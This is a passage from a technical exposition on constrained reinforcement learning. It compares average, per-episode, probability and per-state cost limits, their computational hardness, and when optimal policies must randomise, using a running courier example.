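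Clipping before averaging instead of after can change which policy is best, as a test problem from *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) shows. A spaceship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can travel directly, indirectly or by teleport, and the faster options fail more often. The first objective is to return safely, with a threshold of 0.88 on the probability, and the second is to save time. The best of the nine deterministic policies goes out directly and comes back indirectly, with a success probability of 0.9 and an average time of 14.5. If we clip each episode at 0.88 before averaging, a success counts as 0.88 and a failure as 0, so the average is 0.88 times the success probability. The threshold then no longer allows 12% of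 episodes to fail, because the average reaches 0.88 only if the policy never fails. Only the indirect route both ways meets that condition, and it takes 22.

The multi-objective literature has names for the two orders. To "scalarise" is to turn several returns into one number with some function f. If G is the list of returns from one episode, then

- scalarised expected returns (SER) means f(E[G]);
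- expected scalarised returns (ESR) means E[f(G)].

The two are equal if f is a weighted sum, but clipping makes f nonlinear, so they can differ. The same distinction applies to the first entry of a lexicographic objective, which yields a pair of numbers instead of one. Ding and colleagues give a typical case for each criterion. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling can accept a car journey that is quick on average but occasionally very slow, because travel time adds up over many journeys, so SER fits. A patient weighing a cure against its side effects goes through the treatment only once and doesn't benefit from a good average over other patients, so ESR fits.

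Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* how much SER and ESR can differ. Suppose f multiplies two returns, to reward balance between them, and a policy earns (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. Its average return is (1, 1), so it scores 1 under SER, but every episode scores 0, so it scores 0 under ESR. For concave functions such as the clip, Jensen's inequality implies that ESR is never above SER. With these functions, a policy can therefore look safe under SER and unsafe under ESR, but not the other way round.

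### Why the agent has to know what it has spent

Under an average limit, a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as one that uses the episode's full history. This is not true when the limit applies to every episode.

Suppose each delivery begins on a street that does either 0 or 3 damage, with equal probability, whatever the courier does. The courier then takes Slow or Medium, and total damage must not exceed 4 on any trip. Medium brings the total to exactly 4 if the first street did 0 damage, but to 7 if it did 3, in which case only Slow is safe. A courier who ignores the earlier damage must always take Slow, earning 2, because any chance of taking Medium would break the limit in some episodes. Keeping track of the damage lets the courier take Medium after 0 and Slow after 3, earning 3.5 on average. Increasing the reward for Medium can make this gap as large as we like.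 McMahan and Zhu prove that such gaps exist even in problems with one state, two actions and two steps.

Their remedy is the budget-augmented state, which adds the running cost to the ordinary state. They build the set of augmented states forwards from the start:

1. Begin with the starting state and a running cost of 0.
2. At each augmented state, allow only the actions whose every possible cost keeps the running total within budget.
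3. Add each augmented state that an allowed action can lead to, and repeat until the last step.

The result is an unconstrained MDP, which any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve. If no action is allowed in an augmented state, that state has a value of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids any action that might lead there.

Randomising does not help under an every-episode limit. If a policy chooses between two actions by chance and still meets the limit with probability 1, both actions must be safe. Always taking the one with the higher value therefore keeps the cost within budget and cannot lower the expected reward. McMahan and Zhu apply this argument at each decision in turn to convert any randomised policy into a deterministic one that is at least as good. The policy may still need memory, whereas under an average limit it needs no memory but may need to randomise.

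A probability limit can require a policy to use both randomness and memory. At ε = 5%, the courier needs a coin toss to earn 7.5, since the best deterministic choice is Medium, which earns less. In a navigation experiment from *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), with a limit on the probability of a contact, a learner that mixed routes reached a travel cost of 25.49, against 29.35 for the best single deterministic policy within the same limit. Because memory can also be necessary, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets policies depend on information about the episode so far, as well as on the current state.

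Storing the running total predates the work on anytime limits. In *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012) required the total reward of every episode to stay above a floor, and expressed this by giving totals at or below the floor a utility of minus infinity. They showed that the best policy is deterministic and depends on the past only through the reward accumulated so far. Like the Safety First axiom, their utility function conflicts with continuity, one of the standard axioms of expected utility. It also gives all policies that risk a breach the same value, although, as they note, some may be much worse than others. A thresholded objective that clips each episode avoids this because it ranks those policies by their expected excess.

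Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought the augmented state to deep reinforcement learning. Their method changes the environment with a wrapper and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. The wrapper adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, and once the budget runs out it replaces the task's signal with a fixed penalty. With an infinite penalty, any solution of finite cost solves the almost-sure problem exactly. Training needs a finite penalty, which the agent may accept in exchange for doing better on the task. In the courier's problem, a penalty for going over budget has to exceed 50 before Medium beats Fast, because Fast incurs it only one time in ten.

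Their update rule also reveals a complication with discounting. If the discount factor on cost is γ, the remaining budget after each step is

(budget left − cost of this step) / γ

The division converts the remaining budget into the units of the next step. At γ = 0.99, a courier's budget of 4 would grow to almost 11 after 100 steps without damage. A designer who wants to limit actual damage to 4 units per episode should therefore leave the cost undiscounted, as Sootla and colleagues do for their method in all their experiments.

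### What the computation costs

For a limit on the average, linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) explains that the probability of exceeding a budget is not linear in the occupancy measure, because it depends on the full distribution of an episode's total cost.

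Finding the best policy under an anytime limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. McMahan and Zhu prove this by showing that the knapsack problem is a special case, in which an agent takes or leaves each item in a series. The reward is the item's value, the cost is its weight and the budget is the knapsack's capacity. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

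In practice, the running time of the exact method grows in proportion to the number of different cost totals that can occur. If the courier's damage comes in whole units and the budget is 4, there are only five totals to track. If costs have many decimal places, the number of totals can double with every step. A designer can make the exact problem much easier by recording cost on a coarse scale.

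Rounding works similarly for fine-grained costs. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a grid whose spacing is a tolerance η divided by the number of steps, so the errors in one episode add up to at most η. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the true optimum, and its cost never exceeds d + η. Setting the budget to d − η instead keeps the cost within d, but the policy may earn much less. In their tests on random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded one, with a tolerance of 10% of the budget, took two seconds for 100 steps.

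Later results cover the other limits. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gave an approximation scheme for deterministic policies under average, almost-sure and anytime limits. The 2025 paper extended this to probability limits, for which no polynomial-time approximation had been known, to deterministic policies with several average limits, and to mixtures of different kinds of limit. The number of limits has to stay fixed as the problem grows.

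The method in McMahan's 2025 paper replaces one limit on the whole episode with a limit at each step. For an average limit, the agent enters each state with a budget for the expected cost from there on. It then chooses an action and a budget for each possible next state. The immediate cost plus the probability-weighted average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget. Rounding keeps the number of possible budgets manageable. For a probability limit, the state also includes the running cost, and the budget is the probability of failure still allowed.

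This guarantee relaxes the limit slightly. With a probability limit, the policy exceeds d + η in at most a fraction ε + η of episodes. If ε is 5% and η is 1%, that is up to 6%, so the designer should choose η well below ε. Peng and colleagues' algorithm for expected scalarised returns requires a function without sudden jumps, so it allows clipping but not an indicator of whether an episode went over budget.

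### Average cost and violations in trained agents

Sootla and colleagues compared their wrapper with methods that constrain the average, and plotted the cost of individual episodes. In a pendulum task, the wrapped agents stayed within budget in every evaluation episode, while the average-constrained agents exceeded it in some. In a double-pendulum task, the average-constrained agents had learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. Low costs from the safer starts offset high costs from the rest, which kept the average within budget. When the experimenters hid the remaining budget from the wrapped agent but kept the penalty, it became overcautious, like the courier who always has to take Slow. It left much of its budget unused and did the task worse.

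Newer experiments are less encouraging. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on robot navigation among hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On the task where they tried all five, only one algorithm had an average cost within budget, at 19. The worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 139, and its agent had almost stopped doing the task. They then trained agents that could see the remaining budget, following Sauté RL, in four configurations. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, and the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of more than about 130. Three other ways of tightening the constraint also failed.

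Different budgets may explain part of the contrast. Sootla and colleagues set theirs at the average cost of an unconstrained agent, and a few episodes in their navigation tasks still exceeded it. Tetteh and Fleming's budget was about half the average cost of any agent that performed their task well. On simulated running robots, where the cost counts the time spent above a speed limit, they found that several methods kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget while earning a high reward. They suggest that an agent can control its worst episodes only if episodes that are both safe and productive are already common. Their evidence is a correlation across eight tasks. All the successes were in running and all the failures in navigation, so the type of task could also explain the correlation.

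Average cost can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that adapt to a new task without changing their weights. They compared a baseline with a version that also penalises the predicted cost of each action, and recorded the average cost, the violation rate and the expected excess. The last two are related by

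expected excess = violation rate × average overshoot in the episodes that go over

| Task and agent | Violation rate | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, baseline | 12.3% | about 20 |
| HalfCheetah, with penalty | 15.8% | about 13 |
| Ant, baseline | 35.6% | about 6 |
| Ant, with penalty | 18.4% | about 12 |

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agent with the penalty had a lower average cost than the baseline but went over budget more often. Its overshoots were smaller, so its expected excess was also lower. A thresholded objective that clips each episode would rank it above the baseline on safety, while one based on the probability of staying within budget would rank it below if neither agent reached the threshold. On Ant, which has four legs, the agent with the penalty went over budget about half as often as the baseline but by twice as much, so both had an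 expected excess of about 2.2. The two agents were trained separately, and the penalty explains only a small part of the gap in their violation rates. With the penalty switched off, the agent that normally used it went over budget in only 21% of episodes on Ant. Switching it on lowered this to 18.4% but raised the expected excess from 1.56 to 2.23.

### Which limit suits which harm

An average limit suits harm that adds up, such as wear, energy use or frequent small scratches, when the same party bears all of it. Over 10,000 deliveries, the average damage per delivery under the courier's average-limited policy will usually be between 3.7 and 4.3. If the company only cares about the yearly repair bill, that bill already includes the individual disasters, and an every-episode limit would reduce reward by 3 per delivery for no benefit.

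A limit on every episode suits severe harm that later good episodes cannot make up for, or that falls on different people each time. Sootla and colleagues mention landing a plane, where a 99% success rate may not be good enough. Such a limit is only as reliable as the model behind it, because "with probability 1" covers only outcomes in the model. Fuel can call for either kind of limit. A limit on the average suits the fuel bill, but the level in the tank needs a limit at every moment because, as McMahan and Zhu put it, "a car cannot run on expected or future gas".

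A probability limit is useful when no policy can rule out a breach, or when ruling it out would sacrifice too much reward. However, it ignores the size of the breach. At ε = 5%, the courier's policy would still be acceptable if the disasters on Fast cost 5,000 instead of 50. The limit also gives the agent no reason to be careful in an episode that has already gone over budget. The designer can add an average limit, which lowers the courier's reward from 7.5 to 7 in the earlier table, or use CVaR, which counts both the frequency and the size of the worst costs.

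Every limit except the average also depends on what counts as an episode. An average of 4 per delivery is the same as an average of 80 per day of 20 deliveries. But an every-episode limit of 4 on each delivery bans Fast, while a limit of 80 on each day does not. A courier who tracks the remaining budget can start the day on Fast and be certain of staying within 80, because even if that delivery uses 50, the remaining 30 is enough to make the other 19 on Slow.

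## Applying the limit at the start or in every state

In the proof of equivalence, each policy has one expected cost, measured from the start. Many lexicographic definitions and algorithms instead apply the threshold in every state, to the expected cost from that state onwards. A policy then has a safety value for each state and can meet the threshold in some states but not others. The two formulations can therefore disagree even when both limit only the expected cost.

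### A trip with two legs

Suppose a courier has a budget of 4 for a trip with two legs. The first leg does 0 or 3 damage with equal probability, whatever the courier does. At a crossroads, the courier then chooses between a safe road (cost 1, reward 2) and a quick road (cost 3, reward 5). If q is the probability of taking the quick road, then

C = 1.5 + (1 − q) + 3q = 2.5 + 2q

R = 2(1 − q) + 5q = 2 + 3q.

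In the CMDP, the courier can raise q until the expected cost reaches 4. This gives q = 3/4 and a reward of 4.25.

At the crossroads, thresholded Q-learning keeps the actions whose estimated safety return from there onwards is at least τ and takes the one with the most reward. The estimates are −1 for the safe road and −3 for the quick one. Both pass a threshold of −4, so the courier always takes the quick road, and the average damage per trip is 4.5. The filter ignores damage from the first leg because its estimates cover only later damage. Tercan and Prabhu say this is why the algorithm did badly in earlier experiments by Vamplew and colleagues on tasks with rewards along the way.

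A courier who tracks the budget left (the budget-augmented state) takes the quick road only after a harmless first leg.

| Method | Takes the quick road | Reward | Average cost | Trips over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in each state | always | 5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| CMDP from the start | with probability 3/4 | 4.25 | 4 | 37.5% |
| Budget left | only after a first leg of 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | none |

The filter is also weaker than a real limit in every state. Such a limit would apply at the start too, where always taking the quick road has an expected cost of 4.5. The filter can't enforce it there because the courier has no choice to make until the crossroads.

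More crossroads make the problem worse. A route might have ten in a row, each with a quick road that costs 3 and a safe road that costs nothing. At every crossroads, the filter's estimate of the total cost of taking the quick road is 3, because it is calculated for the safest possible driving afterwards. The quick road therefore passes the filter all ten times, and the trip costs 30. Li and Czarnecki warn that the policies this algorithm finds can be "arbitrarily bad", even if another policy would pass the threshold in every state. They recommend it only for problems that tolerate small local imperfections.

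Tercan and Prabhu found a related failure in a maze where the top priority is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The top priority is rewarded only at the goal. Without discounting, every move passes the threshold because the agent can still reach the goal later, so it may never go there. With discounting and a threshold equal to the full reward, only the last move passes, so the agent takes the fastest route to the goal and ignores the bad tiles on the way.

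### No policy is best from every start

In an ordinary MDP, some policy is best from every state. Tercan and Prabhu define optimality under the thresholded ranking the same way, so an optimal policy must rank at least as high as every other policy from every state. On the two-leg trip, no policy that uses only the current state meets this definition. Always taking the quick road is best from the crossroads, but from the start it ranks below taking it three times in four. Their policy-gradient algorithm scores policies only from the starting state, so it is closer to the CMDP than their definition is.

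Szepesvári's example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the start distribution matters even without a second decision. The example has two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, for no reward or cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which is a credit. The budget is 0. The discount factor is also 0, so only the first step counts.

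Let β be the probability of starting on the left, and p the probability of staying there. Then

R = β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

C = β(1 − p) − (1 − β).

The budget requires C ≤ 0, which means p ≥ (2β − 1)/β. The reward falls as p rises, so the best choice for β above one half is exactly

p = (2β − 1)/β.

At β = 0.6 the agent should stay left with probability 1/3, at β = 0.75 with probability 2/3, and at β = 1 always. Since each start distribution in this range has a different best policy, no stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) is best for all of them. The credit from starts on the right offsets moves from the left, so the more often the agent starts on the left, the less credit there is for each of those starts.

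This can cause trouble when conditions change after training. A policy trained at β = 0.75 moves right a third of the time. If every episode then starts on the left, its expected cost is 1/3, which exceeds the budget of 0.

*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) bounds how much the best achievable reward can change with the start distribution. The bound that was tightest in its experiments requires solving only one CMDP. The solution includes a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint and, for that multiplier, a value for each starting state. Averaging these values over the new start distribution and correcting for the threshold gives an upper bound on the new optimum. For Szepesvári's example solved at β = 0.75, the values are 0 for left and 2 for right, so the bound at a new β is 2(1 − β). This is exact when β is at least 0.5, but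 at β = 0.25 it gives 1.5, while the true optimum is 1. A designer can use such a bound to decide whether retraining is worthwhile, but has to check separately that the old policy still meets the constraint.

Tercan and Ozay also mention a more robust remedy: let the policy depend on where the episode began and solve a separate problem for each start. They consider this impractical when there are many states. It also gives up reward, because slack in the limit from one start can no longer be used for another. In the two-state example, the agent must always stay when it starts on the left, so it earns 1 − β. When β is at least one half, this is half of what the CMDP allows.

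### Haviv's objection

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, argued that a constrained optimum can look wrong from a state the agent reaches later. Haviv appealed to Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Most algorithms for ordinary MDPs rely on this principle to work on one state at a time.

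In Haviv's example, the agent must spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over the long run. From the start, it has an even chance of ending up in a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it makes its only decision:

- action a leads to a region with 5% bad states and a reward of 10 per step;
- action b leads to a region with 10% bad states and a reward of 20 per step.

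From the start, action a gives (20% + 5%)/2 = 12.5%, which just meets the limit, and action b gives 15%, which does not, so the constrained optimum is a. But an agent that began at y would choose b, since 10% is within the limit and b doubles the reward. An agent that reaches y from the start gives up this reward because of a region it can no longer enter.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, replied that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. If the agent reaches y with probability P and has an expected cost of K when it ends up elsewhere, the limit left for y is

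(d − (1 − P)K) / P.

In Haviv's example, the limit at y is (12.5% − 10%)/0.5 = 5%, and only action a meets it. Using this limit restores a form of Bellman's principle. But Chong and colleagues doubted that this would satisfy Haviv, because the limit still depends on events that can no longer happen.

They also showed that the remaining limit can become far too loose. In their example, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, the best affordable plan leaves them broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the formula gives a limit after a win of (30% − 0.99 × 20%)/0.01, or 1,020%. A limit above 100% rules nothing out, so the optimal policy after a win is to squander the money.

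Haviv proposed limiting every sample path, so that the long-run share of time in bad states stays within 12.5% with probability 1. A policy that meets this limit from the start also meets it from every state it can reach, which removes the inconsistency. However, Haviv's own example then has no solution, because half of all runs end in the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions control. If the limit applies only to the two regions that can follow y, the agent chooses b.

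Whether that advice is right depends on what the limit is for. Under action b, the overall share of time in bad states is 15%, which exceeds the 12.5% limit. If the limit applies to a real total, such as a maintenance budget for a whole fleet, the unavoidable damage uses up part of it and a is the right choice. If the limit is a standard of care that applies wherever the agent is, Haviv's intuition in favour of b is sound.

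### A limit that the agent breaks knowingly

In Haviv's example the constrained optimum looks too cautious at a later state, but it can also look reckless. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must choose between two cave tunnels with a limit of 5 on expected wheel damage. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but may be rocky. In the simplified version, a rover that heads for A gets a sensor reading before committing. Half the time the reading indicates rocks and the expected damage from going on is 8; otherwise it is 2. The average is 5, so the best policy under the constraint is to go through A whatever the reading, for a reward of 12. After a bad reading, the rover continues with an expected damage of 8, even though it could switch to the other tunnel and stay within the limit.

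Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". The rover's policy is deterministic, so randomising does not cause it. Solving the problem again after each observation does not fully correct it. A rover that does this switches tunnels after a bad reading, but it chooses its first move as if it would not switch. In their tests, this rover earned 6.12, while one that aimed for tunnel B from the start earned 10 and stayed within the limit.

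They solve this by requiring that, after every possible history, the cost so far plus the expected future cost stays within the original limit. This is the budget-left rule from the two-leg trip, except that it uses expected costs because the rover cannot see the rocks directly. The rule guarantees that some deterministic policy is optimal. It also restores Bellman's principle, once the state includes the remaining budget.

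The loss of reward varied widely in their experiments. On a task where a rover collects rock samples, their method earned 11.77, against 11.98 for a standard constrained method that broke the recursive limit in 41% of runs. On a larger version of the task, it earned 6.61 against 10.78. Some of that gap may come from the search algorithm rather than the stricter limit. With the limit too loose to have any effect, their algorithm still earned only 15.3 on the smaller task, against 24.0 for the standard method.

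### Local slack can restrict too much

Algorithms that use slack in each state have the opposite weakness to the threshold filter. Miura and colleagues call this approach local action restriction, where η is the slack allowed at each decision.

On the two-leg trip, the minimum cost is 2.5, so a budget of 4 is the same as a slack of 1.5 from the start. At the crossroads, the quick road costs 2 more than the safe one. With η = 1.5, the courier can never take it and earns 2, less than half of the 4.25 earned under the CMDP solution with the same total slack. With η = 2, the courier can take it every time, and the average cost rises to 4.5. No value of η gives the CMDP solution, because the rule can only allow or forbid the quick road.

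Longer tasks make η harder to choose. Suppose a trip has ten legs and a total slack of 3, and each leg has a shortcut that adds 3 to the cost, so the courier can take only one. To guarantee the total, the designer has to divide the slack into 0.3 per leg, which rules out every shortcut. Giving each leg the full 3 allows all ten shortcuts and up to 30 in extra cost. If one shortcut has a very large reward, the courier loses all of it under the 0.3 limit. Miura and colleagues cite a proof that local restriction can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum for the slack measured from the start. Tercan and Prabhu note that slacks small enough to guarantee convergence are usually too tight to express what the user wants.

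A true limit in every state can also exclude good policies. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives an example, restated here with a cost limit of 1/2. A risky action leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 and cost 0 or to a state with reward 0 and cost 1. A safe action leads to a state with no reward or cost. The risky action has an expected cost of 1/2, which meets the limit, and an expected reward of 1/2. If every later state must also meet the limit, the state with cost 1 rules out the risky action, and the agent gets no reward.

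### When to limit every state

A limit in every state, like a limit on every episode, suits harm that low costs elsewhere cannot make up for. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. A low expected collision risk when the robot left its depot does not protect the people in the passage. They also describe an online service that must not enter a congested state from which the expected number of failures is too high, even if the number expected at launch was within the limit.

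Gan and Mandal set a fresh limit in each state. After every history that can occur, the expected future cost must be within that limit, regardless of the cost already incurred. Ho and colleagues instead carry forward what remains of the original budget. A fresh limit suits a risk that the agent creates anew for whoever is nearby, while a remaining budget suits a quantity that runs out, such as fuel or tolerable wear. On the two-leg trip, a fresh limit of 4 in every state gives the same answer as the CMDP, because only the limit at the start restricts the courier. This limit would still allow trips that cost 6.

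A limit that applies afresh in every state needs a separate number for each state, because a level that is reasonable on an empty road may be impossible to meet in a crowd. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) takes its limits from a "threshold policy" that the designer supplies, so the designer doesn't have to choose each number by hand.

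Limits that vary between states can also require memory. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the agent begins in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a shared third state, where it can take an action with reward 1 and cost 1. The limit is 0 in one starting state and 1 everywhere else. An agent that ignores where it began must always refuse the action and earns nothing, while one that remembers can take the action after starting in the state with limit 1 and earn γ/2 on average.

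Memory also makes the computation easier. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. When policies can use memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, provided the designer accepts a small violation of each limit. For each state, the algorithm computes the set of reward and cost pairs that policies within the limits can achieve from there. The agent keeps one such pair as its target and updates it after every step, so it doesn't need to store the whole history.

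## When the best policy must randomise, and why fixed penalties miss it

At a budget of 4, a courier who may randomise earns 8 per delivery, while one who always takes the same route earns at most 5. Gaps like this are common under a limit on expected cost. They arise because the limit cuts through the set of results that policies can achieve. That set is easiest to describe by how often a policy takes each action.

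### The linear program behind a CMDP

The occupancy measure of a policy, x(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever with γ = 0.9 and has two actions, of which it picks a with probability 3/4. The discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so x is 7.5 for a and 2.5 for the other action. The courier makes only one decision, so the occupancy measure in that example is the three route probabilities.

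Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these numbers. With a start distribution μ and transition probabilities P, the CMDP becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, where the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′;
- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d;
- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equation for each state makes the number of actions taken there equal to the number of arrivals, including starts. Every x that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, which we recover by division:

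π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ x(s, a)

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the same division to show why memory adds nothing under a limit on average cost. A policy that depends on the whole history also has an occupancy measure, which satisfies the same equations. Dividing gives a memoryless policy with the same measure, and therefore the same reward and cost.

### A budget can cut between two deterministic policies

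Without the cost limit, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP never needs a randomised policy. The cost limit cuts off part of the polytope, which creates new corners on the edges between old ones. If the optimum is at a new corner, the best policy is randomised.

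If we plot the courier's policies by cost and reward, they fill a triangle with corners at (1, 2) for Slow, (4, 5) for Medium and (5, 10) for Fast. A budget of 4 is a vertical line through this triangle. The highest point on or to the left of the line is (4, 8), three-quarters of the way along the edge from Slow to Fast. Medium is also on the budget line, but its reward is 3 lower.

| Budget | Best single route | Its reward | Best reward with randomising |
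|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Slow | 2 | 4 |
| 3.9 | Slow | 2 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Medium | 5 | 8 |
| 4.9 | Medium | 5 | 9.8 |
| 5 | Fast | 10 | 10 |

The two columns of rewards agree only at 1 and from 5 upwards, where the budget doesn't cut an edge between Slow and Fast.

Requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the reward by as much as the difference between the best and worst policies. Szepesvári's two-state example from the previous section comes close. With a 51% chance of starting on the left, the best randomised policy earns 0.98. A deterministic agent has to stay left and earns 0.49, the lowest reward any policy can get.

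### How little randomising is enough

If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the conditions x ≥ 0. The CMDP's linear program has one equation per state and one inequality per limit. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, so with K limits the agent needs at most K actions beyond one per visited state. With a single limit, it needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. In the earlier courier example with limits on both damage and noise, the courier mixed all three routes, two more than a deterministic policy uses.

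Beutler and Ross proved that, with one limit on a long-run average, the best policy is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies. A note added in proof strengthened the result to a policy that randomises in at most one state. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) extended this bound to at most K states for K limits. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) gives the discounted version and also shows that the agent can do all its randomising in the early steps, then follow a fixed deterministic policy.

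The average reward and cost depend on when the agent tosses the coin. In Beutler and Ross's policy, the agent tosses it at every step, and they warn that the resulting averages need not equal the two policies' averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. Suppose a courier can get round a park by turning left twice or right twice. Tossing a fair coin at each corner produces one left and one right half the time, which may not get the courier round the park. Tossing once at the depot and following the chosen plan to the end avoids this, and the expected reward and cost are then exact weighted averages of those of the two plans.

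### Which objectives need randomising

The thresholded and slack objectives have the same solutions as CMDPs with suitable budgets, so they can also need randomised policies. In the two-path problem from Miura and colleagues, randomising within the slack of 0.3 reduced the second cost from 1.0 to 0.7. A deterministic agent has to stay on the upper path, with a second cost of 1.0, because always taking the lower path would raise the first cost to 1, exceeding the slack. Miura and colleagues conclude that methods that search only deterministic policies cannot find the optimum in such problems.

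The strict objective is different because its equivalent budget is m, the minimum attainable cost. No policy has a cost below m, so the budget constraint touches the polytope along a face instead of cutting through it. The corners of that face are corners of the original polytope, so at least one of the best policies is deterministic. The same is true of a threshold that no policy can meet. For the strict case, Shakerinava and colleagues prove the stronger result that a single memoryless deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

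*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on a result by Feinberg and Piunovskiy that deterministic policies are sufficient when states and actions are continuous. Intuitively, an irrelevant detail of the state can replace a coin flip. If parcel weights vary continuously and don't affect fees or damage, the courier can take Fast with the lightest three-quarters of parcels and Slow with the rest. This earns 8 at an average cost of 4, and the route depends only on the parcel's weight.

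### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

A CMDP can be solved as a linear program, but it becomes NP-hard if the agent is restricted to memoryless deterministic policies, as Feinberg proved in 2000 in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete.

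Szepesvári's version of the reduction turns a graph with N vertices into an MDP. Each vertex is a state, each outgoing edge is an action, and the agent receives 1 each time it leaves a chosen vertex s₀, where it also starts. A memoryless deterministic policy always leaves a vertex by the same edge, so there are only two possibilities:

- the agent never returns to s₀, and its total is 1;
- it returns every m steps, and its total is 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

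The agent cannot visit more than N vertices before repeating one, so m is at most N, and m equals N exactly when the route is a Hamiltonian cycle. A lower limit of 1/(1 − γᴺ) on the total rules out policies that never return, and an upper limit of the same value rules out shorter cycles. Finding a deterministic policy that meets both limits therefore solves the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

Finding the best deterministic policy is hard even with only one cost limit. If each departure from s₀ brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the budget is 1/(1 − γᴺ), the best deterministic policy earns a reward equal to the budget only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Checking whether a single average budget can be met is still easy, because it only requires minimising cost.

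For small problems, a designer can use a mixed-integer program, which finds the exact answer but may take exponential time. McMahan's 2024 scheme gives a polynomial-time approximation for a single limit and a fixed number of steps. It resembles the method in the 2025 paper described earlier, but the agent carries forward a demand for expected reward instead of a cost budget. The algorithm rounds these demands down to a grid and computes the lowest cost of meeting each one. The agent then starts with the largest demand whose lowest cost is within budget.

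The scheme rounds only the rewards, so the policy never exceeds the budget, and its reward is within a chosen ε of the best deterministic policy's. The policy may use memory because it carries its demand from step to step. For the courier, the scheme would find Medium, since its guarantee is relative to the best deterministic reward of 5, not to 8.

The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest because the bound on running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states. With 100 steps and 100 states, those two factors alone multiply to 10²⁴.

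### Is it acceptable to randomise?

Szepesvári observes that randomising can be "too hard to sell". If the content each visitor to a website sees is chosen at random, the operator may have trouble reproducing, explaining and accounting for the results. McMahan's example is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies also make it easier for agents to coordinate, because each can predict what the others will do.

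The agent can make its random choices reproducible by drawing them from a pseudorandom generator and logging the seed, so that an investigator can replay any decision. Szepesvári concedes that this doesn't explain to a customer why their parcel went by Fast.

When the limit applies to an average over many deliveries, a fixed schedule can replace the coin. The 1989 paper proves that a round-robin policy is optimal when there is a single limit on a long-run average. Our courier could repeat Fast, Fast, Fast, Slow, which has an average expected cost of (5 + 5 + 5 + 1)/4 = 4 and an average reward of (10 + 10 + 10 + 2)/4 = 8. The schedule is predictable and anyone can audit it.

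Neither remedy resolves the objection that some episodes are knowingly riskier than others. Once the coin or the schedule has picked Fast, the expected cost of that delivery is 5, which is above the limit. This is harmless if the company pays for all the damage, but customers who bear it themselves can reasonably object to being assigned Fast. In that case, the designer should apply the limit after the route is known, which leaves Medium.

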